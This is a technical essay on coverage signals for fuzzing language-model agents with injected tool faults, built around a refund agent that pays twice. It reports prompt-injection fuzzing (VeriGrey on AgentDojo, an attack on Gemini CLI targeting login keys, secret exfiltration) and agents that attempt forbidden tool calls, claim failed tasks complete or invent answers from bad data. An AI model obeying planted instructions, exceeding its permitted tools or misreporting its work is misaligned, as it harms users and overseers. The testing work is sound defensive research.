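# Coverage signals from language-model agent trajectories for choosing which injected faults to keep

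## How a fuzzer decides which faults to keep

A fuzzer is a program that tests software by making many small random changes to an input, running the software on each changed version and recording the runs that go wrong. Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury (2016), in *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain*, trace fuzzing to tests of UNIX tools in the early 1990s. Testers now also apply it to agents, which are language models that work on a task by calling tools in a loop. A customer-service agent, for instance, might look up orders and issue refunds. Problems in an agent's environment can make it go wrong, so a fuzzer can change the environment instead of the request. It does this by injecting faults, which are deliberate disturbances such as a timeout or a stale record.

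The fuzzer cannot keep and build on every altered fault, so it needs a coverage signal, which is a feature computed from the record of a run that indicates whether the run showed something new. For ordinary programs, the signal is usually the set of program branches that the run reached. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) reports that agent testing has no widely accepted standard for measuring how much of a system a set of tests has exercised.

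### The greybox loop

The form of fuzzing that uses a coverage signal goes by the name of coverage-guided or greybox fuzzing. Stripped down, the algorithm that Böhme and colleagues set out runs like this:

1. Pick an input, the seed, from the corpus (the set of inputs kept so far).
2. Decide how many variants to make from it.
3. Make a variant with a small random change: flip a bit, insert a boundary value, delete a block.
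4. Run the program on the variant.
5. If the program crashes, file the variant with the failures. If it does not crash but does something new, add the variant to the corpus. Otherwise throw the variant away.
6. Return to step 1.

*Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026) notes that a blackbox fuzzer's only feedback is the crash. A greybox fuzzer also gets feedback from a few instructions inserted at each branch point of the program. AFL++'s *Technical “whitepaper” for afl-fuzz* describes how this works in American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), the fuzzer that Böhme and colleagues built on. The inserted code records each step from one block of the program to the next, and a run counts as new if it contains a step that no earlier run contained. AFL also compares rough counts, so a block that runs twice instead of once is new, but a loop that runs 48 times instead of 47 is not. AFL discards a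 run made up entirely of familiar steps, even if their overall order is unique, because otherwise the corpus would fill up with trivial variations.

A fuzzer keeps some inputs that caused no failure because changing them can produce one that does. Böhme and colleagues illustrate this with a toy program that checks four characters in order and crashes only on "bad!". A fuzzer that generates four random characters has a one in 2<sup>32</sup> (about 4.3 billion) chance of causing the crash on each try. If it instead keeps any input that passes one more check, and always changes one random character of the newest input kept, each advance requires the right position out of four and the right value out of 256. That is a chance of one in 1,024, so the four advances needed to reach the crash take about 4,096 tries.

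In *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014), Michal Zalewski, who wrote AFL, started with a text file containing "hello" and had AFL fuzz a program that expects JPEG images. Changing the first byte to a particular value still left an invalid file, but the program took a slightly different path before rejecting it, so AFL kept the file. Changing the second byte of that file then completed a valid JPEG header. After about six hours on an eight-core machine, AFL produced a real image, blank and three pixels wide. The rejected files along the way had no value as test results, but they were useful because the next step was a much smaller change from them than from "hello".

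The AFL whitepaper reports two small trials on the UNIX tool patch. In the first, long blind fuzzing reached 265 distinct steps between blocks and AFL reached 2,597. In the second, which began from a valid input, blind fuzzing reached 1,409 and AFL reached 2,040. AFL also found one crash in the second trial, where blind fuzzing found none. These results are good evidence that the loop reaches more code, but a single crash is weak evidence that it finds more bugs. *Fuzzing with Agents?* (2026) questions whether ordinary programs still need the loop, since AI coding agents might be able to write input generators good enough to replace it.

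### Injecting a fault into an agent's run

An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the ordinary program code that parses the model's output, runs the tools and handles errors. Many papers call the scaffold a "harness". Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the scaffold and model together. A trajectory is the full record of one run. It consists of the model's messages, its tool calls, the results and the states they lead to.

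The greybox loop can be applied to agents by replacing the input file with a fault and the branch record with a trajectory. Branch coverage itself works poorly for agents because, as Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) observe in *VeriGrey*, a scaffold executes the same code whether the model asks to read a file or overwrite one.

A simple wrapper around each tool can inject the faults, as in *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025). When the agent calls a tool, the wrapper randomly selects either no fault or one from a list. If a retry could cure the fault, as with a timeout, the wrapper returns an error message without running the tool. For other faults, it runs the tool and then alters the result, for example by renaming a field. At Gupta's medium setting, the wrapper injects faults into 17.5% of calls.

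Random draws suit a benchmark that reports an average, but a fuzzer needs to replay a fault exactly and then change it slightly. Li's design in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) fits that better because it attaches each fault to the *n*th call that matches a given tool and arguments. A fault is then a short record of the tool, the call and what happens to that call, and the fuzzer mutates it by editing one entry. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (2026), which fuzzes agents' stored memory, has a sensible rule for such edits, which is to change one thing at a time so that a tester can attribute any difference in the run to that change. Changes still accumulate, because a mutant the fuzzer keeps can seed a later round.

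### A refund paid twice

For example, an agent that handles refunds normally calls find_order, get_policy, issue_refund and send_email, in that order. In the injected fault, the wrapper runs issue_refund and the payment service pays the refund, but the wrapper then withholds the reply and reports a timeout. Gupta's timeouts cannot produce this situation because they skip the tool.

The agent can now no longer tell from the response what happened on the server. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) distinguishes the response channel, which is what the agent is told, from the effect channel, which is what happened on the server. A timeout message looks the same whether or not the money has moved. A retry completes the task if the first call failed before it executed, but creates a duplicate if that call went through. Liu,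 Liu and Lu (2026) built the tests in *RetryBench* around this ambiguity.

Three runs under this fault are worth telling apart.

| Run | Tools the model called | Refund requests that reached the payment service | Refunds paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, no fault | find_order, get_policy, issue_refund, send_email | 1 | 1 |
| A | find_order, get_policy, issue_refund, issue_refund, send_email | 2 | 2 |
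| B | find_order, get_policy, issue_refund, find_order, send_email | 1 | 1 |
| C | find_order, get_policy, issue_refund, send_email | 2 | 2 |

In run A, the model receives the timeout and retries the refund. In run B, it looks up the order, finds the refund and moves on to the email. In run C, the scaffold retries automatically. It receives the timeout, repeats the request and passes only the successful response to the model. The model's tool sequence is therefore the same as in a normal run, even though the customer has been refunded twice.

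The example assumes that the fault hits only the first refund request, that find_order shows a completed refund at once, and that the refund tool pays every time it receives a request. Some real services prevent repeat payments with an idempotency key, a label on the request that lets the service detect a repeat, and in Li's test environment a repeated refund is harmless. The example also requires the wrapper to sit between the scaffold's retry code and the payment service. Otherwise, the timeout would go straight to the model and run C could not happen.

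Li measured behavior like that in all three runs, using six simulated services with emails, tickets and deployments. When an action had gone through and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they nearly always checked first, as in run B. Two weaker models duplicated it in 18%, as in run A. Across four models and a wider mix of faults, retries inside the scaffold cut the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once from 72% to 50%. Li had told the models to do everything exactly once, which probably made them look more reliable than they are. Without that instruction, duplicates on faults that a lookup can resolve rose from 4% to 7% for the stronger models and from 29% to 51% for the weaker ones.

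### The failure check and the coverage signal

The agent usually will not notice the second payment, so a separate test, the failure check (testers call it an oracle), has to decide whether a run went wrong. Li found that in 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed. For the refund agent, the check should count payments, but it is easy to write a looser one by accident. Anthropic sketches an evaluation of a refund agent whose state check requires a refund with the status "processed", which runs A and C could both satisfy. Li's check uses a ledger of every action the services carried out, so a double charge counts as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it.

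The greybox loop checks for failure first. If the check counts payments, the loop puts runs A and C in the file of failures regardless of the coverage signal. The signal matters for runs that passed, such as run B.

Run B contained something new, a lookup after a timeout, which is a reason to keep its fault and mutate it again. A fuzzer that kept only faults that caused failures would discard it. Suppose the next mutation delays the refund until 90 seconds after the request. The agent looks up the order, finds no refund and issues another, and then the first one goes through. Li tested this kind of delay on the same six models, and their duplicate rate rose from 0.5% to 56%. Li wrote both faults by hand and ran no fuzzer, so the results don't show whether a coverage signal would find the second fault sooner than an engineer with a checklist would. They do show that a small change to a fault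 that strong models handle almost perfectly can cause a serious failure.

A poor signal can make a fuzzer discard such a path. If the timeout in run C hit find_order instead, the scaffold would retry and the second lookup would succeed. Looking up an order twice does no harm. The model's tool sequence would be normal, so a fuzzer that compares only tool sequences would discard this fault, even though moving it to issue_refund would produce run C.

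### Three demands on a signal

A coverage signal for agents has to be cheap, stable under sampling noise and predictive of new failures.

Cost matters more here than in ordinary fuzzing. AFL takes microseconds to compare a run with everything it has seen, and the JPEG demonstration took several hundred million runs. Li's entire study had 25,930 runs, and a single run in one commercial scaffold used about 153,000 tokens, the word fragments that providers usually bill for. The cost of runs already limits how many faults the fuzzer can try, and a signal adds to that cost if it needs a second model to read each trajectory or several reruns to confirm each novelty.

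Stability means that the same input produces the same coverage on every run. Ordinary programs mostly meet this requirement by themselves, but SRLabs' *Fuzzing Made Easy #8* (2026) warns that timers, hash maps or leftover state can make an input take different paths on different runs. It advises testers to exclude the unstable code from the measurement if necessary. With an agent, the main source of instability is the model, which testers can't exclude. When Li ran identical situations twice, the agent's first action after the timeout differed in 18% of pairs, although the fault was the same. A fuzzer that attributes such a difference to the fault records false novelty, since random sampling made the run look new.

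The requirement that coverage predict failure is the hardest to check. In an ordinary program, the two are partly linked by logic, because no test can expose a bug in a branch it never reaches. But an agent can call its tools in a new order for no reason that matters, and a corpus full of such harmless variations would use up the testing budget without bringing the fuzzer closer to finding a double payment.

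The candidate signals sort the refund runs differently. Tool sequences, which Zhang and colleagues use, distinguish runs A and B from a normal run, but not run C. The final state of the environment distinguishes A and C, which each end with two refunds, while B ends like a normal run. Branch coverage of the scaffold's error-handling code picks up the automatic retry in C. A signal based on plan changes would depend on detecting the point in run B where the model put off the email to check the order. The last candidate uses another language model as a judge, which might label run A "retried without checking" and run B "checked first". *FLARE* (2026), a fuzzer for multi-agent systems, measures coverage in roughly this way, using a model to match the log of each run against a list of candidate behaviours.

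## Tool-call sequences as the measure of new behaviour

An agent changes the world outside its own text only by calling tools, so the list of calls is a natural place to look for new behaviour. Zhang and colleagues, who make the strongest case for this measure, argue that each branch in an ordinary program stands for a distinct behaviour, so a run that takes a new branch has probably done something new. An agent's choices happen inside the model, so a run that read an order and a run that paid out money could take the same branches, but their tool logs would differ.

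The argument is weaker for faults than for ordinary tasks because scaffolds contain branches that run only when a tool fails. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) found that existing tests rarely cover these branches fully.

There is also some evidence that combinations of tools matter. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) tested 20 open-source agent applications with a total of 998 tools and confirmed 365 vulnerabilities. Testing each tool separately would have missed 302 of them, because they needed more than one tool. But ChainFuzzer specifically searches for chains of tools that could carry data to a dangerous operation, so its results probably overstate how common multi-tool problems are. It also picks the chains in advance and steers the agent along them, whereas a coverage signal has to be computed from whatever the agent does. *ToFu* (2026), a fuzzer that measures code coverage inside the tools,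 does not address tool sequences and describes finding useful ones across large tool collections as an open problem.

### Recording the calls

VeriGrey, a fuzzer by Zhang and colleagues, puts a thin logging wrapper around each tool. When the agent calls a tool, the wrapper appends the tool's name and arguments to a list, runs the tool and returns the result unchanged. In Python this takes one extra line wherever the scaffold invokes a tool. Someone has to find those places by hand, but many agent frameworks already mark them.

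A team may not need a new wrapper. In *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026) captured trajectories with OpenTelemetry, a common standard for recording what software does as it runs. Huo and colleagues point out that several commercial monitoring platforms also record tool calls, although developers rarely turn those records into automated tests.

VeriGrey first runs all its starting inputs and stores the resulting tool sequences in a database. It then follows the greybox loop and counts a passing run as new if its sequence is not in the database.

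VeriGrey also uses the database to set how many variants it makes from an input. It makes one variant if the input's run used a new tool, one if the run contained a new transition (a tool called directly after one it had never followed before), and one if the whole sequence was new.

These conditions overlap. A new transition always makes the sequence new, and a new tool adds a new transition unless it is the only call in the run. The rule therefore gives one mutation for a new arrangement of familiar transitions, two for a new transition and usually three for a new tool.

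Suppose the refund fuzzer has seen only the normal run. In run B, the agent calls find_order straight after issue_refund. This is a new transition between tools already seen, so the fuzzer gives the fault two mutations. If the agent had instead called escalate_to_human, a tool it had never used, the fuzzer would have given the fault three. This ranking suits a search for rarely used tools, but it is a doubtful fit for choosing faults. Escalating is about the safest thing the agent could do, while the fault in run B is one edit away from causing a double payment.

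### How much of the sequence to compare

A fuzzer can compare tool logs at several levels of detail. The coarsest is the set of tools used, in any order. Adjacent pairs of tools give more detail, and the full sequence of tool names gives still more. The finest is the full sequence with the arguments of every call. The table shows what the fuzzer would find at each level in the three refund runs if it had previously seen only the normal run.

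| What the fuzzer compares | Run A (model retries) | Run B (model checks first) | Run C (scaffold retries) | Possible values with four tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set of tools | Nothing new | Nothing new | Nothing new | 15 |
| Adjacent pairs | issue_refund → issue_refund | issue_refund → find_order, find_order → send_email | Nothing new | 16 |
| Full sequence of names | New | New | Nothing new | 1,024 for five calls |
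| Sequence with arguments | New | New | Nothing new, unless the email's wording differs | No fixed limit |

The set of tools an agent calls doesn't help here, because a normal refund already uses all four. It could only reveal a fault that led an agent to call a tool it doesn't normally use.

Adjacent pairs are the closest equivalent to what AFL records for ordinary programs, but they limit the size of the corpus. The normal run uses three of the 16 possible pairs, so the fuzzer can keep at most 13 faults before it runs out of new pairs. Full sequences impose no practical limit, since four tools allow more than a million different sequences of ten calls.

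Comparing adjacent pairs of calls keeps the corpus small but misses longer patterns. Suppose the fuzzer has already recorded the normal run and run B. In a later run, issue_refund times out before any money moves. The agent looks up the order, finds no refund, rereads the policy, issues the refund again and sends the email. Every adjacent pair in that run has appeared before, so a fuzzer that compares pairs would discard the fault. The fault is worth keeping, though, because the full sequence is new and could lead to a double refund. If the next mutation lets the first refund go through late, after the agent has checked, the same series of calls pays the customer twice.

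AFL++'s *Technical Details* gives another reason to avoid whole sequences: comparing complex traces in full is slow and fragile. Speed hardly matters for agents, because comparing short lists of calls takes almost no time compared with running the model. Fragility still matters, because one extra, harmless lookup anywhere in the run makes the whole sequence new, and agents vary their calls from run to run even without a fault.

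More detail does not always help in ordinary fuzzing either. *Registered Report*, a study of AFL's design choices, found that recording only which steps occurred often worked better than AFL's usual method of also recording rough counts. It suggested using both. For an agent, the same choice affects whether a third retry counts as new after a second has been recorded. Every additional retry is new if the fuzzer compares full sequences, but only the first is new if it compares pairs.

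The arguments of tool calls can matter more than their order. A refund for the wrong amount or the wrong purchase produces the same list of tool names as a correct one. The problem is worse for agents that do most of their work through one general-purpose tool, such as a command line. Zhang and colleagues describe a test on Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, in which an attack targeted private login keys. The agent tried to comply and failed twice before eventually succeeding, using a different shell command each time. A log of tool names might have shown only the same shell tool for every attempt.

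But arguments also contain free text. The refund agent will rarely write the same email twice, so a fuzzer that compares raw arguments could treat almost every run as new. A sensible compromise is to compare the order number and refund amount and ignore the email body. Someone would have to decide which arguments to compare for each tool, and a bad choice could hide a real difference between runs.

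VeriGrey appears to use the finest level. Zhang and colleagues define each entry in the sequence as a tool's name and its arguments, and they mention no step that removes the arguments before the comparison. Elsewhere they describe the signal more loosely, as the tools the agent chose and their order, which would fit a comparison of names alone. Anyone reusing the method would need to settle this first, because the two versions could keep very different numbers of inputs.

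None of the levels reliably flags run C, but that result depends on where calls are logged. The table assumes that the logger records the calls the model makes. A logger below the scaffold's retry code, next to the payment service, would record two refund requests, and run C would look exactly like run A. A fuzzer could keep both logs and treat any mismatch between them as a sign that the scaffold retried a call. It would then also detect the harmless automatic retry of find_order, which a fuzzer that looks only at the model's calls discards.

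### What the feedback added in VeriGrey's experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested VeriGrey on prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in data that the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, messaging, travel booking and banking. It has 97 user tasks and a set of planted tasks for each environment. Each planted task has a hand-written check for whether the agent carried it out.

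Each user task became one fuzzing campaign. The agent worked on the same task up to 100 times while the fuzzer varied the planted text, and the campaign ended early if every planted task had succeeded. Campaigns had an average of 8.7 planted tasks. The success rate is the share of planted tasks that the agent carried out at least once.

With GPT-4.1, VeriGrey reached a success rate of 70.7%, compared with 37.7% for a blackbox fuzzer that did not use the tool log. The gains were smaller with Qwen-3 235B (81.7% compared with 67.6%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (47.4% compared with 36.8%). These gaps are weak evidence of the coverage signal's effect, because the two fuzzers also wrote the planted text differently.

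Zhang and colleagues' ablation is the more useful comparison. They removed the tool feedback from VeriGrey and reran all 97 campaigns with GPT-4.1.

| Planted tasks | Full VeriGrey | Without tool feedback | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 88.1% | 79.1% | −9.0 |
| Medium | 30.1% | 20.2% | −9.9 |
| Hard | 43.3% | 21.6% | −21.7 |
| All | 70.7% | 59.6% | −11.1 |

Success on hard tasks halved. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the feedback favours inputs that lead to long, complex tool sequences, and hard tasks usually take more steps. That seems plausible, but AgentDojo's difficulty ratings also depend on how sensitive the requested action is, so length may not fully explain the drop.

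It is hard to tell which part of the feedback improved the results. The ablated version kept every planted text and mutated each one once, so it lacked both the rule for keeping inputs and the rule for granting extra mutations. The full version also shows the earlier tool sequence to the model that rewrites the planted text. The ablated version is described as using no feedback from tool calls, but the description does not specify whether the rewriting model still saw that sequence.

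VeriGrey may compare arguments, as I read its logging rule. If so, most runs may have counted as new, in which case the rule for keeping inputs would have rejected very little and the benefit would have come mainly from the extra mutations. A tester could check this by removing one rule at a time and counting how many inputs the keeping rule rejects. Repeating the campaigns would also help, since Zhang and colleagues ran one per user task in each setting and did the ablation with a single model from 2025.

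Prompt injection resembles fault injection in that the fuzzer changes what a tool returns while the user's task stays the same, but the failures are different. A planted task usually requires calls that the user's task does not need, so a new tool call is often a step towards the failure. In one example from the paper, the attacker wanted the agent to send a secret to a web address, and the attack succeeded once a run included the tool that fetches web pages. A double refund requires no new tool, and in run C it does not even require a new call by the model. The ablation is therefore decent evidence that tool feedback helps a fuzzer find forbidden calls, but weak evidence that it would help find double payments.

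### Coverage as a score for a whole set of tests

VeriGrey asks whether one run was new. A related approach scores a whole set of runs by how much of the agent they have exercised. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, defines five such measures, each between 0 and 1:

- Tool coverage is the share of the available tools that at least one run called: C<sub>tool</sub> = |T<sub>used</sub>| / |T|.
- Path coverage is C<sub>path</sub> = |P<sub>obs</sub>| / |P<sub>est</sub>|. A path is the ordered list of the agent's actions (reasoning, calling a tool or responding), along with any tool that each action used. P<sub>obs</sub> is the set of distinct paths observed. The estimated total, P<sub>est</sub>, comes from the agent's workflow graph if it has one, or from a statistical estimator called Chao1.
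- State coverage is C<sub>state</sub> = 1 − e<sup>−n/λ</sup>, where n is the number of distinct states reached after grouping similar ones together, and λ is the number a tester would expect for that kind of agent.
- Boundary coverage is C<sub>boundary</sub> = |B<sub>tested</sub>| / |B|, where B is a list of extreme values for the tools' parameters, such as a refund of zero or the largest refund allowed.
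- Model coverage is the share of the language models the agent is meant to support that the tests actually used: C<sub>model</sub> = |M<sub>tested</sub>| / |M<sub>target</sub>|.

The overall score is the geometric mean of the five measures, (C<sub>tool</sub> × C<sub>path</sub> × C<sub>state</sub> × C<sub>boundary</sub> × C<sub>model</sub>)<sup>1/5</sup>, so it is zero if any one of them is zero.

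Most of these coverage measures would do little to help a fault fuzzer choose which faults to keep. A single normal refund brings tool coverage to 4/4, so no fault can raise it further. Model coverage does not change while the fuzzer tests one model. Boundary coverage rises only if a fault leads the agent to pass an extreme value to a tool, for example by returning a stale record with a balance of zero. Path coverage is more useful because the normal run, run A and run B follow three different paths, although run C follows the same path as the normal run.

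State coverage rises by less with each new distinct state. If λ is 50, the first 50 distinct states raise it from 0 to 0.63, and the next 50 raise it only to 0.86. That makes sense for a summary score, but the hundredth new state may be as interesting as the first when deciding whether to keep a fault.

Finding a new path can lower path coverage, the ratio of observed paths to the estimated total. A path seen only once suggests that other paths remain unseen, so it can raise the estimated total faster than the observed count. Bhardwaj shows that this effect fades as testing continues, but a fuzzer that kept a fault only when the ratio rose could still discard a run because it found a new path. The fuzzer should use the count of distinct paths to decide which faults to keep, and leave the ratio for reports.

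Bhardwaj also proposes that, under "mild regularity conditions" the paper does not spell out, a set of tests with higher coverage on all five measures should, on average, detect at least as many defects. The paper cites an experiment in support, but that experiment reports token counts, response times and whether the software recorded each run successfully, and does not compare coverage with defects found. Tests with deliberately introduced regressions were still in preparation, and the agents passed every trial in the paper's separate cost experiment, which left no failures to compare with coverage. The link between coverage and defects in *AgentAssay* is therefore still an assumption borrowed from ordinary software testing.

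### Coverage of the tools and handoffs that a system declares

Path coverage needs an estimate of how many paths exist, and that number grows quickly as tasks get longer. One alternative is to measure coverage of a fixed list taken from the system's design. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes recent research as moving this way, from covering every possible action to showing that tests have exercised the declared workflow and its rules.

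In *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) define coverage criteria for systems in which several agents share a job. They represent the system as a graph whose nodes are agents and tools. An allowed edge joins an agent to a tool it may call, a restricted edge to a tool it must not call, and a delegation edge to another agent that can take over the work. They count only agents that the system can reach from its starting point.

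The graph yields four criteria, which measure coverage of the reachable agents, the allowed edges, the restricted edges and the delegation edges. Each uses the same formula. If O is the list of items to cover and X is the set of tests, then

Cov = |{ω ∈ O : some test x ∈ X provides evidence of ω}| / |O|

and Cov is 1 if the list is empty. The evidence has to appear in the record of a run. For a restricted edge, the absence of a call is not enough, because a test that never came near the restriction would then count as a test of it. The record must show something explicit, such as an attempted call or a refusal.

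The paper's main example is an airline service with a triage agent, an agent for common questions and a seat-booking agent. The service has one tool for looking up answers and another for changing seats. Its graph has three agents, two allowed edges, four restricted edges and four delegation edges, which makes 13 items to cover.

To cover an item, a language model writes a customer request that should trigger the required behaviour but doesn't name the tool or agent. The system runs the request. If the attempt fails, the model gets a record of it as feedback and tries again, up to five attempts in total. In another workflow, the model had to get a general assistant to hand over to a Spanish-speaking one. The first three requests were for help in Spanish or an explanation of a Spanish phrase, and the general assistant answered them itself. The fourth was for a reply in Spanish or a connection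 to someone who could give one, and the general assistant handed over.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh applied the method to ten workflows built with, or modelled on, OpenAI's agent toolkit. Their abstract reports coverage of 54 of 75 allowed edges and 36 of 48 delegation edges, but the body of the paper gives 45 of 65 and 31 of 41. The figures in the body are probably correct, since they match the results for the individual workflows and the stated total of 403 items. Both sets give coverage of roughly 70% for allowed edges and 75% for delegation edges.

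More than half of the missed allowed edges came from one investment workflow. Many of those edges led to handoff objects that the test software could not call as ordinary tools, so the low score is partly due to a flawed list of allowed edges. Other misses involved agents that a request could reach only through two or more handoffs, or specialists whose jobs overlapped.

A hit on a restricted edge means that an agent attempted a call it was not permitted to make. The generated requests caused this on 23 of 248 restricted edges, across six of the ten workflows. In one case, a request for recent viral posts led a social-media agent to attempt a forbidden web search. All of these figures come from single runs with GPT-4.1 mini and simulated tools, so they show that the method can find such problems but only roughly indicate how often they occur.

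Most of this graph is too coarse to use as a signal for keeping faults. The refund system has one agent and four allowed tools, and a normal run covers all five items, so runs A, B and C add no coverage. The restricted edges look more promising. For example, a support agent might not be allowed to issue refunds and have to pass them to a payments agent. If the payments agent times out and the support agent tries to issue the refund itself, the attempt covers a restricted edge and is also a failure worth reporting. The allowed edges could instead be used to list places where the fuzzer has not yet injected a fault.

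Kahani and Bagherzadeh tried a small version of this on the airline service. They made each of the two tools return either an error message or malformed data. A run passed if the agent called the tool, did not crash, gave a substantial reply and did not repeat the raw error to the customer. Runs passed for both tools with both faults. After the error message, the agent told the customer about a technical problem. After the malformed data, it sometimes produced a plausible answer from the bad data, which also passed. Both faults produced the same edge from agent to tool, so a fuzzer that relied on edge coverage would have had no reason to keep the fault that led the agent to make things up.

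## Environment states reached

A fuzzer can also look only at what the agent changed: database rows, files, permissions and sent messages. These changes remain after the run and affect the customer and the company. In run C, the tool sequence is normal but the database holds two refunds, so a fuzzer that compares databases would detect the difference.

Li measured a case similar to run C. In a redelivery fault, the network delivers one request to the service twice. The agent gets a single success message and no error, so it has no reason to act differently. With the six strongest models, 74% of these runs ended with a duplicated action, such as a post, email or ticket. Charges were rarely duplicated because they accept an idempotency key, which these models nearly always sent, and repeated refunds are harmless in Li's test environment.

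State also ignores some harmless variation. An extra order lookup makes the tool sequence new but changes nothing in the database. When Li ran 868 situations twice, the agent duplicated an action in both runs or in neither in 96% of cases. The agent's first action after a timeout was less consistent, differing in 18% of pairs. The comparison somewhat favors state, because a yes-or-no outcome is easier to match than a choice among several actions, and a detailed snapshot of the database would vary more.

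### Where state feedback comes from

Fuzzers for network servers started to track state because how a server handles messages depends on their order. *Stateful Greybox Fuzzing* (Ba, Böhme and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a web server that accepts the body of a request only after its header. If a fuzzer sends the body first, the server rejects it and then handles the header. Sending them in the right order enters the same two pieces of handling code, so branch coverage can be identical, even though a small change to the correctly ordered input is much more likely to reach the code that processes a body.

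AFLNet, a fuzzer from 2020, keeps a message sequence if it reaches a new state, a new transition between states or a new branch. It infers the state from the server's response codes. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *APFuzz* that these codes are a poor guide, since HTTP uses the code 200 to confirm many different kinds of request. An agent's tool responses would be no better, because an error can look the same whether or not the action went through, as in the tests that Lia and Dipta (2026) describe in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*.

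Other fuzzers read the program's internal variables. With IJON, an analyst marks the variables that matter, usually with one line of code each. One example in its repository, *IJON SPACE EXPLORER*, is a fuzzer that can play Super Mario Bros. with these annotations. SGFuzz, by Ba and colleagues, finds the variables automatically. It looks for variables that take values from a fixed list of names, such as "receiving headers", because programmers often use these to track the stage of a conversation. It stores the sequence of values in a tree and keeps any input that adds a node to the tree or reaches a new branch.

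Ba and colleagues tested SGFuzz on eight programs. It reached about 34 times as many state sequences as LibFuzzer, the fuzzer it extends, but exposed known state-dependent bugs only about twice as fast. It also found 12 new bugs, so state feedback clearly has some value. But because bug exposure improved far less than state coverage, a large number of new states shouldn't be treated as a large number of new failures.

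SGFuzz's tree does not cover databases or file systems. SGFuzz lets changes to them build up across inputs, which sometimes exposes further bugs. A fuzzer for the refund agent should instead reset the database before each run and use the database's contents as its signal. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* applies a similar idea to entries in an agent's memory.

### Computing the signal

Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, provide most of a recipe. They built working copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar on top of ordinary databases, and they grade agents on 224 tasks by what changed in the tables. A fuzzer could adapt their method as follows:

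1. Load the same starting data before every run, into a separate copy of the database so that parallel runs cannot interfere with each other.
2. Copy the tables before and after the run, and list the rows that the run added, deleted or changed.
3. Normalise the list by removing details that vary for no useful reason, such as timestamps and random identifiers.
4. Apply the state abstraction, the rule that decides which states count as the same.
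5. Sort the result, write it in a fixed format and compute a hash, a short fingerprint that is almost certain to differ if the text differs.
6. Look the hash up in the set of hashes from earlier runs. If it is missing, the state is new.

For the second step, Pysklo and colleagues define three lists, where T<sub>before</sub> and T<sub>after</sub> are the two copies of a table and pk is the primary key, the column that identifies a row:

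Δ<sub>add</sub> = T<sub>after</sub> \ T<sub>before</sub>

Δ<sub>del</sub> = T<sub>before</sub> \ T<sub>after</sub>

Δ<sub>mod</sub> = {(x, x′) : x.pk = x′.pk and x ≠ x′}

The backslash means "rows in the first copy that are not in the second". Taken literally, these definitions put a changed row in all three lists, because its old version is missing from one copy and its new version from the other. A fuzzer can avoid this by comparing only the keys to find added and deleted rows.

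In the third step, it is safer for the fuzzer to rename identifiers in order of creation than to delete them. The first new refund then always becomes refund-1, and any row that refers to it uses the new name. If the fuzzer deletes the identifiers, it can no longer match support tickets to their refunds.

MongoDB has a built-in command that hashes a database's collections, which are MongoDB's version of tables. The command is meant for checking that copies of a database match, and a single new timestamp would change the hash, so it can't replace the third step. The command also blocks writes until it finishes.

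The fuzzer should let all outstanding requests finish before it takes the final snapshot, as Li's test environment does before grading a run. If the fault delays the refund by 90 seconds and the agent gives up after a minute, a snapshot taken when the agent stops misses the refund.

A fuzzer can log each change as it happens, as Li's ledger does, instead of comparing two snapshots. The log also includes changes that the agent later undoes.

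### Which states count as the same

Most of the difficulty is in deciding which states to treat as the same. *Program State Abstraction for Feedback-Driven Fuzz Testing using Likely Invariants* (2020) explains that fuzzers came to use code coverage as a proxy for program states because a program can have infinitely many of them. A refund database also has too many possible states to track individually, though the problem is smaller.

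Suppose the customer is owed $40 for one order. Each row in the refund table holds a refund number, the order number, the amount, the status, a reason written by the model and the time of creation. The comparison table shows three abstractions of these rows. The coarse one keeps only the number of refunds per order, the medium one keeps the order number, amount and status, and the fine one keeps the full rows. The last two cases in the comparison are new. In both, a stale record leads the agent to refund $400, and in one the agent then also issues the correct $40 refund without reversing the first.

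| Refunds for the order at the end of the run | Coarse: number of refunds | Medium: order, amount and status | Fine: full rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 (normal run and run B) | 1 | $40 | New on every run |
| $40 and $40 (runs A and C) | 2 | $40, $40 | New on every run |
| $400 | 1 | $400 | New on every run |
| $400 and $40 | 2 | $400, $40 | New on every run |

The coarse abstraction merges different failures. It groups the $400 refund with a normal run because both have one refund. It also groups the last case with run A, although the last case began with a stale record and run A began with a timeout. A fuzzer that had already recorded run A would therefore record no new state for the stale record.

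The fine abstraction separates states that should count as the same. Every refund gets a new number and creation time, so even two normal runs produce different hashes. The fuzzer would therefore keep every fault, and the signal would not help choose among them. Removing the numbers and times would not be enough, because the model will probably word the reason for the refund differently each time. *StateAFL* (2021), which infers a server's state from its memory, warns that a misleading picture of the state creates redundant states and wastes test inputs.

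The medium abstraction separates all four cases, and two normal runs match. It can still produce too many states if a fault changes prices at random, because $41, $42 and $43 would each count as new. One fix is to record only whether each refund is below, equal to or above the amount owed. If all refunds have the same status and the order has at most two, this leaves ten states: one with no refund, three with one refund and six with two. A similar choice arises in fuzzing game-playing and robot-control agents, and *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) mentions a fuzzer that simplifies the state with a grid.

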